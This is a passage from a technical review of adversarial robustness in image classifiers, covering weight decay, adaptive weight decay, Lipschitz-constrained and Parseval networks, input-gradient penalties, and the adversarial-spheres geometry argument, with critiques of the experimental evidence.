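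The strongly decayed network had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the other. To compare their robustness, Tanay and Griffin altered one image of each digit until the network classified it as the next digit with high confidence. They first rescaled each network's scores so that both were equally confident on ordinary test images. Otherwise, the decayed network could have seemed more robust just because smaller scores make it harder to reach a given confidence. The decayed network still needed larger perturbations, and these made more sense to human observers.

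Strong weight decay improved both clean accuracy and resistance to attack, so the network did not become more robust merely by fitting the data less well. But the test used only ten images and did not measure robust accuracy.

Tanay and Griffin say weight decay is clearly not a complete solution. It has less effect in more nonlinear networks. They think this may be a fundamental limit, but that controlling the size of the scores more carefully during training might overcome it.

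Galloway and colleagues tested weight decay on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network that had about 185,000 parameters and no batch normalisation. They appear to have used adversarial training both with and without weight decay, so the experiment doesn't test ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy for perturbation budgets below 16/255. The largest gain was 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255, the network without weight decay did better, but its accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

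PGD is a much stronger test than FGSM for a deep network, but Galloway and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which did not yet exist, or any gradient-free attack under the L∞ norm. Gradient masking is still unlikely, because PGD lowered the accuracy of the network trained with weight decay only slightly more than FGSM did. This suggests that the network was nearly linear around each image and that its gradients were useful to the attacker. Accuracy also fell to chance as the allowed perturbation grew.

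Galloway and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results do not support their claim that weight decay seems superior to adversarial training. They compared their small network with Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet, which has about 250 times as many coefficients. Under L∞ attacks, the small network was more accurate only for budgets above 40/255, five times the usual limit. It was also more accurate when they randomly swapped 26% of the pixel values (63.1% against 31.7%). But the networks also differ in depth, size and use of normalisation, and the small one probably had adversarial training too, so any of these factors could account for the results.

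### Lower confidence with the same mistakes

Strong weight decay makes a network less confident, which can look like robustness. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained the same fully connected network on MNIST with several strengths of weight decay and attacked each version with FGSM. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the allowed perturbation grew, so no strength of decay was consistently best. The confidence curves were clearly separated, with stronger decay linked to higher confidence in the wrong answers.

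Smaller coefficients can lower a network's confidence without changing any of its decisions. In a ReLU network with L layers and no additive constants, multiplying every coefficient by c multiplies the scores by

c^L.

Halving all the weights of a three-layer network therefore divides its scores by eight. If there are two labels and their scores differ by 8, the difference falls to 1, and the probability of the preferred label falls from 99.97% to 73%. The same adversarial examples still work.

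Low confidence in wrong answers can still be useful, because a person could review the inputs a network is unsure about. Li and colleagues call a network "misleading" if it is confidently wrong under attack and "unreliable" if it is wrong but unsure, and consider the second less bad. But this protection is limited if the attacker knows about the review, because a somewhat larger perturbation may produce a confident mistake.

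Finding no effect on accuracy is not conclusive either. The networks trained for only ten epochs, and Li and colleagues chose a weak attack because a stronger one might have hidden the differences between the networks. FGSM can also fail when large scores make the gradient vanish. The networks with little weight decay may therefore have looked more robust than they were, which would hide a benefit of stronger decay.

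Li and colleagues also tried two replacements for the last layer, neither of which has linear coefficients or forces the label probabilities to add up to 1. Both networks kept more of their accuracy under strong FGSM attacks than the standard network did. Removing only the constraint on the probabilities raised accuracy up to an attack budget of about 0.1 and lowered it beyond that. The coefficients of the last layer may therefore contribute to vulnerability, but the new designs changed more than the coefficients, and FGSM may simply work less well against them.

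### Weight decay during adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting, so regularisation has a more obvious role in training them. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and an L∞ budget of 8/255. They tried 17 strengths of weight decay, from 0.00005 to 0.005.

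With weak decay, robust accuracy on new images fell late in training. Strong decay prevented this fall, known as robust overfitting, but also stopped the network from fitting the training images well, so its robust accuracy was lower overall. The best value was 0.00089, and even this allowed some robust overfitting. Adjusting a fixed weight decay to reduce one problem worsens the other, which helps explain why Rice and colleagues found it no better than stopping training early.

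In one CIFAR-100 experiment, Ghiasi and colleagues increased the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.00281 and left the rest of the training recipe unchanged. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 22.6% to 26.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.2%. A comparison between two training methods can therefore be misleading if only one has a well-chosen weight decay.

### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi and colleagues propose adjusting the strength of the decay at every step. Apart from momentum, each training step adds two terms to the coefficients w: −ηg, which reduces the loss, and −ηλw, which shrinks the coefficients. Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With a fixed λ, the balance between the two shifts during training because the length of g changes. Adaptive weight decay keeps the balance constant by choosing

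λ = r ‖g‖/‖w‖,

where r is the desired ratio between the two terms. For most of their CIFAR experiments, Ghiasi and colleagues used r = 0.022, so the decay term is always about 2.2% as long as the loss term. They also smooth λ slightly from one step to the next. The following table compares this rule with a fixed decay of 0.00089 when the coefficients have a total length of 10.

| Length of the gradient g | Decay term relative to loss term, fixed | Decay term relative to loss term, adaptive | Value of λ, adaptive |
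|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.9% | 2.2% | 0.00022 |
| 1 | 0.89% | 2.2% | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 0.089% | 2.2% | 0.022 |

The adaptive rule therefore shrinks the coefficients most when the loss would change them most. Ghiasi and colleagues think this discourages a network from memorising wrong labels, which can produce large gradients late in training. In ordinary training on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels deliberately changed, the adaptive rule raised accuracy on clean test images by about 4 points compared with a fixed decay. On the unmodified dataset, it left 3.3% more of the training images unfitted without reducing test accuracy, and many of those images had wrong or ambiguous labels. Because memorising wrong labels makes networks more vulnerable, the adaptive rule could also improve robustness, but Ghiasi and colleagues did not attack these networks.

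They did attack adversarially trained networks, using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. In the next table, the first number in each cell is for the best fixed weight decay and the second for adaptive weight decay. The norm is the L2 norm of all the coefficients together.

| Dataset | Norm of the coefficients | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.58 → 7.11 | 84.31% → 87.08% | 45.19% → 50.03% |
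| CIFAR-100 | 51.32 → 13.41 | 60.15% → 61.39% | 22.53% → 27.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.62 → 15.01 | 47.87% → 48.46% | 16.73% → 19.74% |
| SVHN | 102.11 → 5.39 | 92.04% → 93.04% | 44.16% → 47.10% |
| FashionMNIST | 14.39 → 9.05 | 83.96% → 85.42% | 78.73% → 79.24% |
| Flowers | 19.94 → 13.87 | 90.98% → 90.39% | 32.35% → 39.22% |

Robust accuracy rose on all six datasets, and clean accuracy rose on five. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains in robust accuracy, because AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gain on CIFAR-10, because two further comparisons with the same design and budget gave gains of 4.9 and 4.3 points.

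However, the baseline was weaker than it needed to be. Ghiasi and colleagues trained for 200 epochs in their main experiments, which is too long for a network with fixed weight decay, even though they kept the version with the best validation result. They also tried other training lengths on CIFAR-10.

| Epochs | Robust accuracy, best fixed decay | Robust accuracy, adaptive decay | Gain in points |
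|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0% | 49.5% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 46.6% | 51.2% | 4.6 |
| 200 | 45.7% | 50.0% | 4.3 |
| 300 | 44.5% | 48.8% | 4.3 |

If each method trains for whichever of these lengths suits it best, the gain is 3.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the same comparison reduces the gain from 4.6 points to 1.6. Adaptive decay still does better, but much of its advantage in the main experiments comes from being less harmed by training for too long.

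The gains also depended on the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10, adaptive decay added 4.9 points for networks trained and tested with a budget of 8/255, but only 0.5 points at 2/255. On ImageNet, where the networks did not overfit, the best adaptive setting reached 26.8% and the best fixed setting 26.7%. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the method works best when there is overfitting to prevent. If weight decay directly reduced a network's sensitivity, it should also have helped on ImageNet.

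Other ways of adapting the training step improved robustness less than adaptive decay did. AdaDecay, an earlier method, varies the decay from one weight to another but keeps the average strength fixed. It reached a robust accuracy of 24.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.5% for fixed decay and 27.2% for adaptive decay. LARS, which adapts the learning rate of each layer, made almost no difference on its own.

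### Perturbing the coefficients instead of shrinking them

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, regularises adversarial training without penalising large coefficients. It looks for coefficients at which the loss under attack stays low even after a small, harmful change to the coefficients themselves. In simplified form, the objective is

minimise over w: max over ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of J(w + v, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

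Here v is the change to the coefficients and γ sets its largest relative size. At each step, the algorithm perturbs the images, then moves the coefficients in a direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient at that point, restores the original coefficients and updates them with that gradient. Halving w also halves the largest allowed v, so small coefficients alone cannot satisfy the objective.

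The idea has a partial connection to changes in the input. If W is the matrix of coefficients in the first layer, changing an image from x to x + δ has the same effect on that layer as adding

V = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

to W, because Vx = Wδ. The relative size of V is at most ‖δ‖/‖x‖, so altering an image by 1% of its length is equivalent to altering the first-layer coefficients by at most 1%. But an attacker can choose a different δ for every image, whereas AWP uses a single v for a whole batch. AWP therefore cannot replace adversarial training on perturbed images, although it may stop the network from fitting those images too precisely.

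Ghiasi and colleagues compare AWP with other published methods on the WideResNet-32-10. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 48.5% with standard adversarial training and 53.1% with AWP. On CIFAR-100, the difference was much smaller, at 24.8% and 25.2%. These results come from another group's training recipe, which was designed to limit robust overfitting.

Ghiasi and colleagues combined adaptive decay with ASAM, an optimiser that, like AWP, favours coefficients whose loss stays low under small changes, which ASAM measures relative to the coefficients' size. They did not test adaptive decay with AWP itself. Adaptive decay and ASAM together reached a robust accuracy of 54.0% on CIFAR-10 and 29.7% on CIFAR-100. ASAM helped only when the weight decay was suitable. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, adding ASAM raised robust accuracy from 27.2% to 29.5% with adaptive decay, but left it at about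 22.5% with a fixed decay of 0.0005. Shrinking the coefficients and searching for stable ones therefore seem to help in different ways.

### Did smaller coefficients cause the gains?

The networks with adaptive decay had smaller coefficients and were more robust, but this does not show that the smaller coefficients made them more robust. Ghiasi and colleagues say only that the smaller norms "might contribute" to better generalisation and a reduction in robust overfitting.

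WideResNets normally apply batch normalisation before or after most of their convolutions, so the scale of most of their weights barely affects the output. A fivefold difference in the weight norm is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the output responds to a change in the image.

The training losses support the same conclusion. Ghiasi and colleagues added the penalty for a fixed decay of 0.00089 to the training loss of both CIFAR-10 networks. The total was 0.58 with fixed decay and 0.08 with adaptive decay. Subtracting the penalty, calculated from the norms, leaves about 0.02 and 0.06, so nearly all of the difference comes from the size of the coefficients. When training with fixed decay ended, the network evidently still had coefficients that were larger than it needed.

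A larger reduction in the norm also does not predict a larger gain in robust accuracy. On SVHN, adaptive decay made the norm 19 times smaller and raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points, while on Flowers it reduced the norm by less than a third and raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points. Different datasets are hard to compare, but if the norm directly affected robustness, there would probably be some pattern. Within CIFAR-10, a strong fixed decay also produced small coefficients and prevented robust overfitting, but robust accuracy was lower because the network could no longer fit the data.

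A more likely explanation is that adaptive decay changes the course of training, since decay on a normalised layer acts like a higher learning rate. In ordinary training on CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues found that the effect of adaptive decay depended strongly on the learning rate. When they set the learning rate to 1, ten times their usual value, the network with fixed decay reached a clean accuracy of 7.9%, while the one with adaptive decay reached 77.6%. This gap suggests that the adaptive rule keeps training stable, apart from any effect small coefficients have on the finished network.

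An experiment could separate the two explanations by training with adaptive decay but rescaling each normalised layer's weights to their original length after every step, with the learning rate adjusted to keep the relative change per step the same. If robust accuracy stayed as high, the smaller weights would have been only a by-product. In networks without normalisation, such as LeNet and Galloway and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network, rescaling the weights would change the scores and hence the loss, so the size of the weights could still contribute directly to their modest gains.

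## Do direct penalties on sensitivity work better?

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights, but an attacker exploits how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in the input. If weak regularisation makes networks fragile, penalising that response should protect them better than weight decay does. Some methods limit how much each layer can enlarge a perturbation, and others penalise the input gradient at the training images. Both approaches have produced much larger gains in robustness than weight decay, although the early evidence for them was weak.

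### Limiting how much each layer stretches a perturbation

Weight decay only loosely controls a layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, a matrix that preserves the length of every vector has squared coefficients that add up to 100. A matrix that stretches one direction tenfold and removes the other 99 has the same sum. Weight decay therefore penalises the two equally, but the second can make a perturbation ten times larger.

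Yoshida and Miyato (2017) penalised large spectral norms directly in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*. This improved accuracy on new data, as they intended, but such an improvement is not evidence of resistance to attack.

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, did aim at resistance to attack. After each ordinary training step, they adjusted every hidden layer's matrix W by the rule

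W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

A matrix stretches different directions by different factors, called its singular values. The rule changes a factor s to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.1, a factor of 2 falls to 1.4 and a factor of 0.5 rises to 0.54. Both move towards 1, whereas weight decay would shrink both.

Cisse and colleagues also changed how residual networks combine a layer's input with its output. These networks normally add the two. Even if neither part enlarges a perturbation, their sum can double it, so ten such additions can enlarge it 1,024-fold. Parseval networks take a weighted average instead, which cannot enlarge the perturbation.

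The table shows their results for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 under FGSM. It gives the size of the perturbation as a share of the image's length.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, 1% | Accuracy under FGSM, 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Parseval | 96.3% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 95.5% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Parseval and adversarial (FGSM) | 96.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

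The ordinary network already had weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation, so the Parseval method provided a gain beyond theirs. On CIFAR-100 the gain at 1% was larger, from 44.6% to 55.4%. But the networks were tested only against FGSM, and Madry and colleagues later trained a network that resisted FGSM almost perfectly and failed completely under PGD. The Parseval results may therefore overstate the robustness of all four networks.

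Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, raised two further objections. The Parseval rule ignores batch normalisation, which can enlarge a signal after the matrix has preserved its length. A small Lipschitz constant also does not by itself make a network robust, because rescaling the scores changes the constant without changing any of the network's decisions.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) partly avoids the second problem by comparing two networks with similar accuracy. Both are small, fully connected networks that classify about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. One was trained with weight decay and had an upper bound of 7,619 on its Lipschitz constant. The other was trained with constrained spectral norms and had a bound of 15.2. Fooling the constrained network took larger L2 perturbations, and its accuracy fell more gradually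 as the perturbations grew. However, the networks were also trained with different optimisers, and 45% is a low accuracy for this dataset.

### Why the layer-by-layer bound can be loose

A known Lipschitz constant can guarantee that no attack within a certain distance will succeed. Suppose the highest score leads the next by M, and the vector of scores can move by at most L times the L2 size of a perturbation. An attacker does most damage by lowering the leading score and raising its rival equally, which changes the lead by at most √2 L‖δ‖. The label is therefore safe against every perturbation smaller than

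M/(√2 L).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls this distance a certificate. Computing it takes one ordinary run of the network and no attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate at least as large as the budget. It is a guaranteed minimum for accuracy under any attack within that budget, whereas accuracy measured under a particular attack is an upper estimate.

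The difficulty lies in finding L. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound, but it can be far too high even when ReLU switches no units off. Take a ReLU network with three layers, two signals and no constants, in which each layer only rescales the signals:

| Layer | Factor for signal 1 | Factor for signal 2 | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
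| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whole network | 2 | 2 | 2 (product of the layers: 16) |

The input (3, 1) gives scores of 6 and 2, a lead of 4. The certificate calculated from the product is 4/(16√2) = 0.18. The actual distance to the decision boundary is 1.41, eight times as far, because the layers stretch in different directions. A penalty on the product would push this network to change even though its sensitivity is much lower than the product.

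Orthogonal matrices avoid this source of error. They preserve the length of every vector, so the direction of a perturbation entering the next layer does not matter. ReLU can still keep a network from reaching the allowed sensitivity. The simplest ReLU network for the absolute value |x| adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If both matrices must have a spectral norm of at most 1, the steepest version this network can produce is ½|x|. Designers of constrained networks therefore often replace ReLU with operations that preserve length, such as sorting pairs of signals or taking the absolute value.

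### Networks with a built-in limit

A penalty like Parseval's only pulls the matrices towards the desired form. Later designs guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, apart from rounding errors. Many train unrestricted parameters and use a fixed formula to convert them into a suitable matrix. Others start with orthogonal matrices and use an optimiser whose steps keep them orthogonal.

The limit is of little use without a suitable loss. Brau and colleagues point out that a constrained network can have valid certificates that are all close to zero, because nothing in its training made the leads large. One remedy is the loss

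max(0, √2 Lε − M),

where M is now the lead of the correct label. The loss is zero only when the certificate for that label covers the whole budget ε. In an unconstrained network, a large lead means little. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2 and lost it within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A constrained network had a certificate of about 0.24 for the same image, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.34.

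*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that its networks have the highest certified accuracy in its comparison on nearly every measure. The optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal, and the network mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting signals sideways, which preserves length. The CIFAR networks in the table were also trained on generated images.

| Dataset | L2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
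|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy is only about three points below that of ordinary networks. On ImageNet the loss is severe, since ordinary networks can reach 84%. The two ImageNet networks have about two billion coefficients each, so the loss is probably not due to their being too small. The guarantees also cover only small perturbations. An L2 guarantee of 0.42 on CIFAR-10 covers every L∞ perturbation up to about 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, an L2 guarantee of 1 covers L∞ perturbations only up to about 0.7/255.

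Within those budgets, the improvement over ordinary training is large. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues had 4.5% accuracy under an L2 attack of 0.25. A LipNeXt network with 64 million coefficients, trained without generated images, had a certified accuracy of 59.2% at 0.28 and a clean accuracy of 81.5%. If the certificates are correct, no attack up to that size can bring its accuracy below 59.2%. But the network's loss also rewarded large leads, so the result does not show what the limit on sensitivity would achieve with ordinary training.

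The amount of data matters here too. When Hu and colleagues enlarged this network to 256 million coefficients, clean accuracy rose to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%. A strict limit on sensitivity evidently does not prevent robust overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

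Certificates can also be wrong if the program that computes them is faulty. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues examined the reference code for GloRo, an earlier certified method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 budget of 1.58, although attacks produced adversarial examples within that distance. A common approximation of the spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so it can be too low. If it returns 0.8 for a network whose true constant is 1, every certified radius is 25% too large.

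### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

A limit on the Lipschitz constant applies to every possible input, including ones that look nothing like a photograph. Standard attention layers, which many modern networks use to relate different parts of an input, have no finite Lipschitz constant. An input-gradient penalty is less demanding because it measures sensitivity only at the training images.

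Such a penalty follows from adversarial training when the L∞ budget is small, because the linear approximation behind FGSM is then accurate. Moving each pixel by ε in the harmful direction adds ε times the size of its gradient to the loss, so

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ε‖∇ₓJ(x)‖₁.

Adversarial training therefore approximately minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's components. Under an L2 budget, the penalty is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

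The more sharply the loss curves, the smaller the budget must be. A logistic regression with 784 inputs and coefficients with a mean absolute value of 0.05 has an ordinary loss of 0.018 on an example where the correct label has a score of 4.

| Budget ε | Exact loss under attack | Loss plus gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.654 | 0.089 |

At the larger budget, the penalty misses most of the increase in loss caused by the attack, even though the score is linear. This is because the loss is nearly flat at the original score and much steeper near the decision boundary, which the attack almost reaches.

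A network can also lower the penalty without becoming more robust, by enlarging its scores until the loss gradient almost vanishes. A gradient penalty that appears to work should therefore be checked with a test that can detect this kind of gradient masking.

### What happened when researchers penalised the gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with an input-gradient penalty and found that these networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. Examples made for the penalised networks also fooled other networks, and people judged the resulting mistakes more reasonable. But resistance to transferred examples is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows a network's weights can make examples for it directly.

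Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each pixel. They tested networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against FGSM, DeepFool (which searches for the nearest decision boundary) and JSMA (which alters a few influential pixels). The penalty greatly improved robustness to all three attacks and barely changed clean accuracy. It generally worked better than adversarial training, and combining the two worked better still.

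These claims did not hold up in harder tests. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) describe the results of earlier work on gradient and Jacobian penalties as inconclusive or poor on large datasets such as ImageNet. They suspected that ReLU was part of the cause. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, which makes a penalty on the gradient hard to minimise. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with ReLU and with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape, and attacked them using AutoAttack with L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

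| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.3% | 32.6% |

The penalty almost matched adversarial training with GeLU, but with ReLU it ruined clean accuracy as well, so the problem was optimisation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that training also failed without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a low initial learning rate, which may explain some of the earlier poor results.

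The main experiment used a Swin Transformer, a larger image network with attention layers and smooth activations. A network already trained on ImageNet was trained further on unaltered images, with an L1 penalty on the input gradient. The adversarially trained network was trained on images altered by a three-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
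|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in about 63% of the computing time per batch. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this result, because the evaluation used AutoAttack. The gap between the penalty and adversarial training grew from 0.4 to 4.5 points as the budget increased, as expected of an approximation that is accurate only for small perturbations. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by another 1.5 points.

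This is the best evidence that a lack of regularisation contributes to vulnerability, because the penalised network never trained on an attacked image. Its training already included weight decay, so the improvement came on top of any gain from weight decay. However, the penalty also approximates the adversarial training objective, so blaming vulnerability on a lack of this kind of regularisation is almost the same as blaming it on a training objective that leaves out the points near each image. The result doesn't support the idea that networks are fragile because their weights are too large in general.

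Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin Transformer with a penalty that encouraged its gradients to follow the edges in the image but did not limit their size. The network reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 76.8% clean accuracy. The gradients may have become smaller as a side effect, but the result suggests that robustness depends partly on which patterns a network responds to, not only on the size of its gradients.

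### An exact penalty for larger budgets

For some losses, adversarial training equals ordinary training plus a penalty at any budget. Suppose a classifier's output f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the label y is 0 or 1, and the loss is |f(x) − y|. For an example with label 0, the loss is f(x), and the attacker raises it to the highest value of f within the budget. The loss under attack is therefore

f(x) + [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f(x + δ) − f(x)].

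The term in brackets is the penalty, and the penalty for label 1 has the same form with the sign reversed. Averaged over the data, the penalty is a version of total variation, a measure of how much a function rises and falls. As an L∞ budget ε shrinks, the penalty approaches the gradient penalty ε‖∇ₓf‖₁.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) analyses what this penalty selects when combined with weight decay. In two-layer ReLU networks, as the numbers of examples and hidden units grow and both penalties shrink at matching rates, the best solutions approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss on unaltered data. Among all such classifiers, this one has the smallest sum of the average input gradient and a measure of how large the network's coefficients need to be.

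The proof concerns the best solutions to the training problem, which gradient descent may not find, and doesn't cover standard adversarial training with the cross-entropy loss. But experiments with deeper networks agree with it. When Lunk and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with small budgets, clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training, but the input gradients were much smaller.

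The theorem suggests that when several classifiers are equally accurate, a weak sensitivity penalty can select the least sensitive one without reducing accuracy. The extra sensitivity of the others is then a failure of regularisation. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gradient penalty reduced clean accuracy by 6.4 points. Part of that loss may come from imperfect training, but a penalty this strong probably also suppresses fragile patterns that help to classify unaltered photographs.

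## What vulnerability would remain without these three causes?

An experimenter can use a synthetic task to rule out scarce examples, wrong labels and short training together. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) designed such a task in *Adversarial Spheres* and still found adversarial examples. Other researchers have looked for deeper causes of vulnerability in the geometry of high-dimensional space, the size of the input, and a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

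### Two concentric spheres

Each input in the task is a point in 500-dimensional space. The points of one class lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and those of the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that kept every altered point on its original sphere, so that its true label could not change, and still found errors. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was on average only 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

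The geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains the remaining vulnerability. Suppose a classifier's errors fill a cap around one pole of a unit sphere and cover 1% of its surface. In three dimensions, this cap is a small patch, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, because a single coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap covering 1% of the surface must therefore extend to within 0.10 of the equator, and a typical point is about 0.10 away from the cap.

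A cap is also the best case. An isoperimetric inequality, which compares the size of a region with the size of its surroundings, shows that any other arrangement of the same number of errors lies closer to the average point. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to an error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution.

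| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error, 500 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

Doubling the distance from its value at a 1% error rate requires cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and the measured distances were all close to this limit. A network with eight layers and 29 million coefficients did no better, relative to its error rate, than a much simpler one.

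The simple network squares the signals in its single hidden layer. It labels an input according to whether

Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ²

is greater than 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input and the numbers αᵢ depend on the network's coefficients. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited examples, training reached a perfect solution. With a million examples, the network again made no errors on 20 million new points, but more than 300 of its 500 values were outside the range.

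Wrong values can cancel out on random points. Suppose half of the αᵢ are 1.2 and the other half are 0.39. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so its sum is about 0.8, and the network labels it correctly. The network makes an error only if about three quarters of the squared length is in the first group, which happens by chance for fewer than one point in 10¹⁵. An attacker can cause this error with a perturbation of length 0.26.

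In the simple network, a shortage of examples fully accounts for the vulnerability, since unlimited data removed it. The geometry also helps explain why a shortage too slight to affect measured accuracy can still leave errors near almost every point. Longer training did not solve the problem. When Gilmer and colleagues started from values that were all correct, further ordinary training reduced the average loss but moved some values out of range, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

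The choice of learner also affects how many examples the task needs. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the same task because a random point on the outer sphere is typically at a distance of 1.84 from another outer point but only 1.64 from an inner one.

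### Errors near real images

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and the limit for them is much looser. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. The network's low error rate on clean digits therefore does not require it to be this fragile. Adversarial training has also made MNIST networks more robust without reducing their clean error.

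Adding random noise to images gives a version of the argument that needs no assumption about the images themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in which flat boundaries replace caps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each moves it a distance of about 5.5. If a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy versions, at least half of them lie within 0.23 of an error.

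This result holds for any classifier, but it concerns only the noisy images. For the clean image in the middle, the nearest error is also 0.23 away if the decision boundary is flat, but could be further away if the boundary is curved. The result explains neither kind of failure, but it links them, because a network that makes errors in moderate noise must also be fragile near those noisy images, whatever caused the errors.

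### Theorems about every classifier

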